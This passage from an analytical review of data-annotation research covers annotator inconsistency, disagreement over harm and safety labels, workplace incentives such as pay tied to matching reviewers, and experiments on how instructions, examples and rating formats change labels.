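Chew and colleagues tried to separate such explanations statistically. Their division of labeling error into item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise, described earlier, assumes that each item has one correct label. For tasks where that is doubtful, they add the fit between annotator and item, which gives each annotator a stable reading of their own:

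annotator's intended label = shared reading of the item + this annotator's departure from it on this item

An annotator can have a general bias, such as calling nearly everything offensive, or can depart from their usual judgments on a particular item, as when someone who is usually lenient always takes offence at "You're being ridiculous".

To estimate these components, Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs from the same kind of inference task. Four annotators labeled the pairs and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

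Chew and colleagues counted errors by two standards. A label was wrong by the consensus standard if it differed from the one the group had settled on, and wrong by the personal standard if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. They also modelled whether each judge accepted each label. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variation in acceptance, as a standard deviation on a scale where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.7.

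| Source of variation | Label differs from consensus | Annotator rejects own label | Judge accepts a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| The annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| The annotator who judged it | – | same person | 1.08 |
| The labeling round | 0.22 | – | – |
| The match between the two annotators | – | – | 0.48 |

Error rates, measured against the consensus labels, varied most between items. The odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items, which would raise a typical annotator's error rate from about 6% to 35%. Part of this link is built in, because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of annotations to identify which items were ambiguous.

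Ambiguity had the opposite effect by the personal standard. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and the odds of rejection were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People who disagreed with the consensus on an ambiguous item mostly stood by their label two months later, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the labels in this task are better described as differing personal readings than as errors around a single truth. They rely partly on the large differences between annotators in the middle column. But those annotators were judging their own labels, so the differences combine how well people label with how strictly they judge. The last column separates the two, and nearly all the variation is in the judging. The annotators probably differed less in their labeling than in how readily they accepted an explanation.

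The match between annotators is better evidence for personal readings, since it means some people found certain colleagues' reasoning more convincing than others did. The effect is modest, though, and some of it may come from people approving their own reasoning, because four of the 16 combinations of annotator and judge paired people with themselves. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators can match because they share a shortcut, such as looking for repeated words. With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are also rough.

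### Disagreeing with oneself

Asking annotators to choose a label again is a more demanding test than asking whether they accept the old one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The model that wrote one of the answers had access to personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

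The participants chose the same answer again in 51 of the 75 cases (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%). They were choosing the answer they would rather receive, so the changed choices can hardly be due to misunderstanding what a supervisor wanted.

Such inconsistency could reflect either carelessness or the lack of a settled preference, and the 68% fits both explanations if ties are set aside. If participants had a settled preference on every pair but chose against it by accident 20% of the time, they would choose the same answer twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If they had settled preferences on only 36% of pairs and picked at random on the rest, the rate would also be 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68%.

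The difference matters because repeating the labels would correct accidental choices but could not reveal preferences that people don't have. A third attempt would not distinguish the two explanations, since under both, people would make the same choice three times in a row on 52% of pairs. The predictions first differ at the fourth attempt, by only three percentage points.

Carelessness should change strong and slight preferences equally often, whereas if people changed their choices because their preferences were weak, the slight ones should change more often. Slight preferences did change more often, by 15 points, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in so few comparisons from ten people.

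Supervisors can be inconsistent too. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who annotated three Sumerian myths three times each, five weeks to ten months apart. She divided the text into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". She knew the categories well because she had devised the scheme herself.

Shvets placed segment boundaries fairly consistently across attempts, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.73, but chose functions less consistently, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.29. In two of the myths, the same function began one step earlier or later than in another attempt about twice as often as chance would produce. Careless errors would have been more scattered. However, Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, and another reader's labels might not show it. The scheme also consisted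 only of category names, and written definitions might have made the labels more consistent.

If this expert's first attempt had supplied the gold labels for a project, her own later attempts would have failed the check.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that annotators sometimes have no preference to report. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly random answers on some issues.

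Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could not see what preference anyone might have about such an exchange. In 14 cases, they thought the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, as when someone gave 47 points to an answer that only repeated the question. They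 classified the remaining case as a real but unsettled opinion.

The classification depends on the answer, not on what the annotator was thinking. Inattention is easy to spot when an answer is plainly broken, but with a greeting, an annotator who has no opinion and one who isn't reading can give the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but someone who passes can still score a greeting without reading it. They also acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they selected only inconsistent cases.

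### Inconsistent judgements of harm

Their claim about harm uses data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). The raters saw an example of each extreme and relied on their own values for everything in between, so they had no supervisor's standard to misapply. They disagreed most about prompts of medium to fairly high harm.

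Li and colleagues also asked about raters' backgrounds and values. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues take the small effects of traits as a sign that disagreement is partly systematic. But much of the variation remains unexplained, and with only one rating per person, it is impossible to tell how much of it is instability.

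Ghafouri and colleagues tested for instability by comparing ratings of similar prompts. In three pairs that they considered equivalent, raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The average ratings of those two requests were 80 and 65. Random answers would not move the average that far, so many raters must have reacted to the wording in the same direction. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some raters may have seen a real difference between the requests.

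They also report that dropping inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix puts the figure at 11.3%. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two (28 of 150).

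The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They counted annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within themes compared with random selections of their own ratings. By this measure, an annotator who gives 10 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one looks less consistent than one who gives 90 to both. But Li and colleagues had written the prompts to range from benign to harmful, so careful annotators' ratings should vary within a theme.

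This could also explain why the consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. People who condemn whole subjects will be more consistent and harsher than people who judge each request on its details. If so, a project that filtered out "inconsistent" annotators would lose some of its more discerning ones. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the annotators dropped were careless or had no preferences.

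### Inferring an annotator's rules

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer the rules each annotator uses to decide what is unsafe from the annotator's labels. They don't ask for explanations, because people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision and explanations are expensive to collect.

The method has three steps:

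1. Language models draw up a list of concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition", and record which ones appear in each text. The main list has 483 concepts.
2. A simple model learns to predict one annotator's labels from those concepts. One version gives each concept a weight. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is present". Both treat a text as safe unless they find a reason to call it unsafe.
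3. The researchers compare the models fitted to different annotators and list the concepts or rules that only one of them uses.

They first tested this on language models acting as annotators. They instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method correctly found that the first relied on concepts related to drugs and the second on concepts related to weapons. In another test, they had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that had supposedly made them unsafe. The fitted model and the annotator agreed on the new label for most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

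Instructions to ignore weapons or drugs produce large differences between annotators, and ordinary differences are harder to detect. The fitted models got 17% to 29% of five language models' labels wrong on new texts. On one of the two datasets, any two of those language models disagreed on only 10% to 20% of texts. A difference between two inferred sets of rules may therefore reflect a poor fit rather than a real difference between annotators.

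Oesterling and colleagues then studied human annotators, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 annotators each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations and safety experts supplied gold labels. The researchers fitted rules to the gold labels and looked for annotators whose rules differed.

Some annotators called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. The task was to judge only the chatbot's response, so Oesterling and colleagues count this as a mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such responses safe, but the researchers attribute these disagreements to the policy, which did not clearly cover them.

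Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority labels of demographic groups to find differences in values. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the response unsafe, while older annotators more often accepted it. College graduates were more likely to object when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. These differences may not come only from values, because the groups may also have read the policy differently. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values.

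The researchers sort the inferred rules into mistakes, unclear policy and values by comparing each rule with the instructions and with the annotators' backgrounds. An annotator who marks a conversation unsafe because of what the user said may have misread the task, or may have understood it and believe that a friendly reply to a harmful remark is itself unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show "which annotators disagree on what, but not why".

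A supervisor could find out by restating that only the chatbot's response counts and having the same annotators label the conversations again. Those who had misread the task should change their labels, and those who still object would be disagreeing with the policy. Shortening the 356-word necklace answer without changing its advice would test whether its length had caused that split. Researchers who study finished labels have to guess at such causes, because nobody changed the instructions or the answers to see whether the labels would change. Oesterling and colleagues came closest by editing texts to remove a suspected cause and checking whether the label changed, but they ran this test only on language models.

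## What annotators and managers say about purpose and instructions

Finished labels do not show what annotators thought a task was for, or whether they chose a label because they believed it was correct or because they expected a reviewer to accept it. To learn this, researchers have interviewed, surveyed and worked alongside annotators and managers.

### Labeling without knowing the purpose

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The interviews were with annotators and managers at these two companies, managers at three larger annotation companies, and staff of a Berlin firm that uses labeled images.

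In Sofia, a team labeled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. They chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Ali (a code name) picked the annotators, briefed them, answered their questions and reviewed their work, but did not know what the labels were for. "I don't ask about this," he said. Only the company's founder, Eva, had some idea, and she was partly guessing. She believed the client was building an app that drivers could use to report damage to insurers or car rental companies.

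The right label for car damage can depend on what the app is for. A long scratch across two expensive panels may count as severe if the app estimates repair bills, but it is trivial if the app decides whether a rental car can go out again. For the rental decision, a broken headlight is severe. The client's step-by-step instructions may have settled such cases, but the client regarded its labels as a strategic advantage and did not let the researchers publish them.

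Car-industry experts described the same problem in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a study of the labeled images and sensor recordings that train driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The study draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. A machine-learning expert at a supplier of safety software reported that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the labels would train. As an example of how purpose matters, a testing expert at a carmaker said annotators should avoid drawing boxes that make objects look too small, because the car relies on those boxes to avoid collisions. An annotator who doesn't know this has no reason to prefer a box that is slightly too large to one slightly too small.

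For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk and dropped 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. Respondents often found subjective ratings and judgements of sentiment confusing. When asked what would have helped with such questions, 69.1% chose the purpose of the question, 50.0% context, and 34.9% the platform that would use the labels. The reporting is slightly inconsistent, since the percentages fit 152 respondents rather than the 148 that should have remained, and the paper's introduction says that "nearly half" wanted to know more about how the labels would be used.

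Respondents still requested information about the purpose more often than anything else, but this does not show that having it would improve their labels. They could choose several options, and few people would turn down an explanation. Their answers also have limits, as 52.0% said that questions about age lead them to answer untruthfully. Huang and colleagues conclude that explaining how the labels will be used helps workers give good ones. Testing that requires comparing labels made with and without the explanation, as the experiments in the next section do.

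### How instructions change on the way

The experts Saeeda and colleagues interviewed complained that some guidelines were too long and others left out essentials. One, at an annotation company, said annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand a task. A university researcher described a project in which annotators had to mark "relevant" pedestrians. The guidelines did not strictly define relevance, so annotators interpreted it differently. It was also unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted.

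One more sentence in the instructions could settle the scooter question, but the testing expert pointed out that nobody can write rules for situations nobody has foreseen. In those situations, knowing the purpose could help annotators decide. If they know that the labels will teach a car when to brake, they can ask whether the car might have to brake for this person.

Instructions also change as they pass between firms. A carmaker sets the requirements, suppliers pass them on, and an annotation company briefs the annotators. The university researcher said that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they arrive. A machine-learning expert at a carmaker said that teams that label their own data tend to explain details in meetings instead of writing them down, and people forget them. Another interviewee had used a set of categories from the United States that did not include trams.

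If everyone at an annotation company receives the same altered instruction, their labels diverge systematically, and comparing them with another company's labels might reveal this. Annotators could also report that a rule makes no sense, but a quality expert at an annotation company said the process often has no feedback loop, so teams repeat their mistakes.

Most of this evidence is second-hand, because the interviewees were mainly engineers, researchers and quality specialists describing what annotators understood. Saeeda and colleagues also kept only the problems that came up more than three times in the interviews, so their list of 18 shows what experts mention repeatedly, which may differ from what causes the most labelling errors.

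### Whose interpretation prevails

Miceli and colleagues object to research that traces biased labels mainly to annotators' prejudices. In the projects they observed, clients usually chose the categories and annotators had little say. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) call instructions a tool for imposing the client's worldview on a dataset. They add that some labeling tools offer only predefined labels, and some platforms give workers no way to comment on them.

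A client who pays for labels can fairly expect annotators to use the client's categories, which is why guidelines exist. But those categories may be arbitrary or unfair. If they are, annotators who apply them perfectly will reproduce the unfairness, and no measure of agreement between annotators and supervisors can detect it.

The fieldwork also showed that the person who settles a disagreement may not know what the client wants. When the annotators in Sofia labeled car damage inconsistently, Ali called them into the office for what Eva called "alignment meetings". Eva thought most problems came from misunderstood requirements or differing interpretations rather than laziness, and she wanted everyone to understand the images in the same way. The meetings could get the annotators to agree with each other and with Ali. But Ali did not know what the labels were for, so he had only the client's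 written instructions and Eva's final check to keep his decisions in line with what the client wanted.

Miceli and colleagues observed an annotation team in Buenos Aires as it devised its own categories. A large local company, which planned to hire the best of several annotation firms, had asked each to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. While watching the video, the annotators suggested adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and analyst approved. The team wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and several members worried about what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," the reviewer said. Once the team had settled these questions, its members could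 label consistently without knowing whether the client wanted SUVs counted separately.

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) note that annotators who are in doubt or disagree often trust their managers' judgement. That helps if the manager knows what the client wants, but if the manager is guessing too, the annotators all adopt the same guess. In Semafor's *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built*, Posada raised the same worry about majorities who misread the guidelines.

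### Why managers pursue agreement

Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in North America in late 2025. All had worked as annotators, and nine had also managed annotation projects. Seven calculated agreement between annotators. Most of the managers tried to make agreement high because they felt they needed it to convince outsiders, such as peer reviewers, that their labels were valid. One interviewee described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Four said that high agreement does not necessarily mean that the labels are correct.

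Pursuing agreement can change what the labels measure. One interviewee worked on a project that searched trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as sexualized descriptions of women. Speakers constantly interrupted each other, so annotators could not tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer stretches of text, expecting this to increase agreement. It may well have done so, but several references to a woman's sex life could then count as one. The labels therefore contained less information about repetition, which the project needed because, in the interviewee's view, repetition makes such remarks more influential.

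Three interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous but still needed a single label for each. Some managers also judge labels by a standard that differs from the instructions. Harvey and colleagues cite interviews by Catanzariti (2025) with people who labeled emotions in videos of faces. The labels were supposed to record emotional states at specific moments, but practitioners judged them by whether a model trained on them could predict broader outcomes, such as whether someone was generally sad.

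Ten interviews cannot show how common these practices are, especially since Harvey and colleagues looked for people with varied experiences and opinions. But the admissions are credible, because researchers have little to gain from saying that they pursue a number they distrust. An annotation expert in the car-industry study did not share their doubts, and said that different annotators' labels "should align to ensure accuracy", as if agreement guaranteed correctness.

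### When pay depends on a match

On Mechanical Turk, a requester who rejects a piece of work doesn't pay for it, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rate. Many requesters admit only workers with very high rates. Huang and colleagues cite research that recommends a cutoff of 99%, but the median respondent in their survey considered 98% reasonable. A worker who has completed 100 tasks falls below 99% after a second rejection. Respondents complained that requesters reject work without explaining why, so workers have to guess what the requester wanted.

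Workers at annotation centers in China also have to meet strict targets. For *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who labeled data, and one researcher worked as an intern at a center for nine weeks. Clients typically required an accuracy rate above 95%. One worker who had been both an annotator and a reviewer said that "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements". Labels went from annotators to reviewers, then to quality inspectors, and finally to the client's inspectors. Labels that failed at any stage came back for correction, or the project counted as a failure. Managers used pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining to keep accuracy up. Sixth Tone, a news outlet that covers China, likewise describes centers with timers, correction slips and rework orders.

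These accuracy rates are probably closer to acceptance rates than to rates of independent agreement, since a team can reach 98% either by labeling well or by learning what its reviewers accept.

*The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), based on fieldwork in China, links high accuracy targets to financial insecurity and poor health among annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite its finding that managers often treated all labels with low agreement as errors, even when disagreement was widespread, and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Harvey and colleagues argue that widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions are ambiguous or the data lack necessary information. If careful annotators split 60 to 40 on an unclear item, a project that pays only for the majority label would reject 40% of their labels.

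Refusing to pay for disagreement also gives annotators a reason to change their answers. Suppose an annotator compares two chatbot answers without knowing how the developer will use her choice. She thinks the shorter answer is better, but expects the reviewer to prefer the longer one 75% of the time. If she gets paid only when she matches the reviewer, she has good reason to choose the longer answer. Colleagues who make the same guess have the same reason, so agreement rises whether or not the supervisor wanted it to. If the project also decides what counts as correct by majority vote, each annotator who switches makes the longer answer a safer choice for everyone else.

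The same incentive can also improve labels. If reviewers understand the supervisor's intention and explain their rejections, annotators who try to match the reviewers' judgments will produce labels closer to what the supervisor meant. The danger is greatest when reviewers are also guessing at that intention, as Ali may have been.

Each part of this account has support. Miceli and colleagues documented annotators and a reviewer who did not know the purpose, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues documented the penalties. But neither study compared labels with the client's own judgement before and after a penalty took effect. Interviews can show that annotators worry about rejection, but not how many labels they change because of it, and annotators may not always notice the changes.

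Some annotators may let a language model guess their labels for them. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that people hired to train OpenAI's models cheated by using AI. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarization task. If several annotators copy their labels from the same model, high agreement among them mostly shows that the model is consistent.

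Workers outside China and Mechanical Turk also face opaque standards. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among the conditions that data workers in the United States face. The union campaigns on behalf of these workers, so its report is better evidence of their complaints than of how many projects have these conditions.

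### Reasons for telling annotators little

*The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a newsletter summary of reporting on the industry, explains that employers hide the client and the application from annotators to protect trade secrets. A description of the purpose could show a competitor what product a company is planning.

Explanations and careful checks also take time. Seven of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that limited money, time or other resources kept them from regularly using expert annotators. An interviewee in the car-industry study said that manually reviewing so much driving data was too expensive. In Sofia, Eva doubted that an explanation would always help, because she thought many people found it hard to imagine what the data were for.

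Managers also have some reason for suspicion. Huang and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97%, but still had to discard more than a quarter of their responses. They found spam easiest to spot in written answers and warn that it might go unnoticed in rating or classification tasks. They suggest paid qualification tasks, which let requesters screen and train workers before the main job, reducing the need to reject work later.

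Stating the purpose could also bias the labels. If annotators know a company wants to show that its new chatbot is better than the old one, they may favour answers they think came from the new one. Researchers who want people's untutored judgements, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did, have a similar reason to say little. Extra information can also increase disagreement. Huang and colleagues note that details about a speaker, such as race or age, can affect whether annotators consider a remark harmful.

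These are good reasons to withhold the client's name or the result a researcher hopes for, but annotators often need neither. A carmaker could tell annotators that the car uses the boxes to avoid collisions, so they should draw the larger box when they are unsure. That would explain the label's purpose without revealing much about the product.

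## Experiments that change the instructions, purpose or format of a task

The interviews did not show whether telling annotators the purpose of a task would change their labels. An experiment can test this by having similar groups of annotators label the same items under different conditions. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance then comes from the conditions.

### Asking for a fact or a verdict

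Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) that gave annotators the same task in two forms. Some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. The two questions have the same answer if the code bans exactly what the description covers, but annotators were less likely to report a broken rule than to report the features that break it.

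Fleisig and colleagues think the annotators were considering the consequences, such as penalizing someone over a dress code. Annotators may also want stronger evidence before they accuse someone, or may assume that a rule has sensible exceptions. The finding matters to a supervisor who plans to train a model to enforce a rule. Suppose she asks annotators only for facts, which seems more neutral because she can apply the rule herself afterwards. If they say that 40 of 100 outfits have the banned feature, but people asked about the rule would find only 30 violations, a model trained on the factual labels would report a third more violations than people would. Agreement coefficients would not reveal this difference.

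Factual labels suit a shop whose customers search for clothes by description. A school that wants a model to judge pupils' clothes the way people would needs the annotators' verdicts on whether an outfit breaks the dress code. But if the school wants to enforce the code to the letter, the annotators' leniency is an error.

### Inviting opinions or prescribing a rule

A supervisor can ask annotators for their own opinions or ask them to apply her rule. She needs to decide which before she writes the guidelines, because the same disagreement means different things in the two cases.

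Suppose ten annotators read a joke and six call it offensive. If their supervisor asked for opinions, nobody has made a mistake, and adjudicating the split would discard the information she wanted to collect. If she asked whether the joke breaks a written rule, either at least four annotators are wrong or the rule does not settle the case, and she should find out which.

When the instructions give only a short definition, some annotators will set their opinions aside to follow it, and others will use their opinions to fill its gaps. The supervisor then can't use their disagreement to measure either the range of opinions or the rate of errors.

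A survey of opinions is only as representative as the people who answer it, and Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that American workers on Mechanical Turk were younger and more often white than the US population. A rule needs enough detail for different annotators to apply it the same way. Fleisig and colleagues also cite a machine-translation study by Popović (2021) in which detailed instructions increased agreement. Few experiments also check whether clearer instructions bring labels closer to what the supervisor wanted.

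### Settling doubtful cases in advance

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, compared workers' labels with those a supervisor wanted. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk only a question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and asked them to search the web for pictures for which the answer was unclear. The workers gave each picture a short description. The researchers, acting as supervisors, then chose some of these pictures, decided on the right label for each and added the labeled examples to the instructions. Other workers then labeled a set of 40 images, with nine people labeling each one.

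Some of the finds surprised the researchers. One worker tagged a Chihuahua "toy dog", which is an established term for small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. Workers who could see earlier finds produced 14 valid examples out of 15, compared with 9 for those who searched alone, but the number of different examples likely to help annotators rose only from four to five.

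The researchers gave each question two possible meanings and tested them separately. The table shows how often labels matched the intended meaning.

| Question | What the supervisor wanted | No examples | Random examples | Doubtful cases, described in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs only | 76% | 83% | 91% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70% | 66% | 91% |
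| Is there a fake dog? | Animals that people mistake for dogs | 48% | 59% | 79% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Toys, statues, drawings and other objects | 79% | 86% | 87% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69% | 79% | 91% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Children's toys | 93% | 96% | 97% |

The doubtful cases helped most when the supervisor meant something unusual. Written descriptions worked better than pictures alone on all six tasks, perhaps because a single picture does not show which of its features matter.

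Random examples could make annotators less accurate. When the supervisor wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, accuracy on such animals was 37% without examples, 15% with random examples and 74% with descriptions of doubtful cases. The random examples may have confirmed the everyday meaning of "dog". Each percentage seems to be based on only 27 answers, so the drop from 37% to 15% could partly be chance.

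Well-chosen examples also affected labels for cases they did not mention. After learning that a robot dog did not count, annotators correctly rejected stuffed dogs 89% to 100% of the time, up from 22% with random examples. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to foresee every case, but one badly chosen example can spread an error to many items.

With random examples, the majority of the nine annotators was usually wrong about the doubtful images on two of the tasks, probably because most of them understood the question in its ordinary sense.

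The gains would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection of photographs, because Pradhan and colleagues deliberately filled their set with ambiguous images, some of which came from the same kind of search that supplied the examples. The experiment still shows that clarification can bring labels closer to a supervisor's intention. Clarification worked equally well whether the supervisor wanted wolves included or excluded, so it would presumably work as well if her intention were misguided.

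### Separate teams, separate rules

In *Common Law Annotations* (2023), Lee, DeLucia and colleagues studied what happens when annotators have to clarify vague instructions among themselves. Twelve researchers worked in six pairs, scoring chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and how human the replies seemed. They started with a one-sentence definition of each quality. Information content, for example, was the amount of information a reply conveyed.

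The members of each pair scored 50 replies separately, then discussed their differences for half an hour. Two pairs rescored the same 50 replies after each discussion until their average weighted kappa reached 0.7, then did the same with a new set. The other four pairs moved on to new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7. Memory may explain part of the difference, since the first two pairs were rescoring replies they had just discussed. Their agreement dropped when they moved to new replies, although they needed fewer repeats to reach 0.7 again.

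Researchers agreed more with their partners than with members of other pairs. The gap was small for appropriateness, because every pair asked whether the reply made sense in the conversation. For information content, one pair judged replies by how specific they were, and another by their length and factual accuracy. Two pairs gave a relevant reply at least a 3 even if it added nothing new, while two others scored such replies low. The pairs were similarly split on whether a reply that merely repeated the other speaker could seem human.

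These conventions could reverse a comparison between chatbots. GPT-3 ranked first for average information content among ten sources of replies, including people, in the ratings from one pair's group, but ninth in another group's ratings. Someone who saw only one of these results would have had no reason to suspect that the ranking depended on a group's private definition.

Each pair then wrote guidelines for workers on Mechanical Turk. Lee and colleagues admitted only workers who had agreed closely with the researchers in a trial. This table gives the average kappas for workers who used guidelines written by the four pairs that did not rescore replies.

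| | Appropriateness | Information content | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Workers with different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers agreed only slightly more when they shared guidelines, and their agreement was far below what the researchers had aimed for. The researchers evidently left some of what they had learned from their discussions out of the guidelines. Two of the pairs had developed similar ideas about information content. In the fourth round, a researcher from one had a kappa of 0.39 with a researcher from the other, but at most 0.09 with anyone in the two pairs that counted new information. Yet workers using these two pairs' guidelines had a kappa of only 0.17, no better than workers using guidelines from pairs that had disagreed.

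The sample was small, and all twelve researchers co-wrote the paper. The pairs had no supervisor, so none of their definitions was wrong. If someone had told them that information content meant new facts, they could have argued about how to apply that definition instead of inventing their own. Without such a decision, a high kappa shows that a pair has settled on a convention, but another pair with an equally high kappa may have settled on a different one.

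### Scores or comparisons

An experiment can keep the instructions the same and change the form in which annotators give their judgments. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the common belief that people compare two answers more reliably than they score each one. They had 33 computer-science students judge the quality of 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with two students for each pair. They left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. Each student scored the answers from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, chose between them or indicated no preference.

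Neither format was clearly more reliable. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons, which also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into preferences, two students made the same choice 54% of the time, versus 59% when they compared the answers directly.

However, the two formats mostly produced disagreement on different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart. On a scale from 0 (no ambiguous items in common) to 1 (all in common), the overlap between the formats was 0.25. It would have been roughly 0.11 to 0.15 if ambiguous items had fallen at random in each format, so a few items were hard in both.

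Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task's design than on the items, and that the two formats measure related but different things. Their experiment can't fully support this, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. With only two labels per item, one careless answer can make an item look ambiguous, and that disagreement may disappear when the same task is repeated unchanged.

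The students' direct choices matched the choices implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie, and in 12% of cases the scores and the direct choice favored opposite answers. But in the ChatGPT-history experiment described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, even though the format stayed the same. Here too, ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the difference between scores and comparisons.

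Replacing students with language models also changed which items annotators disagreed about. Dsouza and Kovatchev used eight small language models as annotators, taking the answer to which each model assigned a higher probability. Most of the pairs of models they compared had kappas above 0.8, although several pairs were two versions of the same model. The overlap between the items that divided models and those that divided students was below 0.07, so a supervisor could not use disagreement among models like these to find the items that would divide people. Larger models agreed more with the students' labels, but none had more than eight billion parameters, so current models may behave differently.

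### Written rules for model annotators

Developers now write long documents about how their chatbots should behave and use models to check answers against these documents. Giving a model annotator the whole document every time removes one cause of human disagreement, forgetting the instructions, but does not eliminate disagreement.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour, and had them judge whether each of 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Any two of the models agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance.

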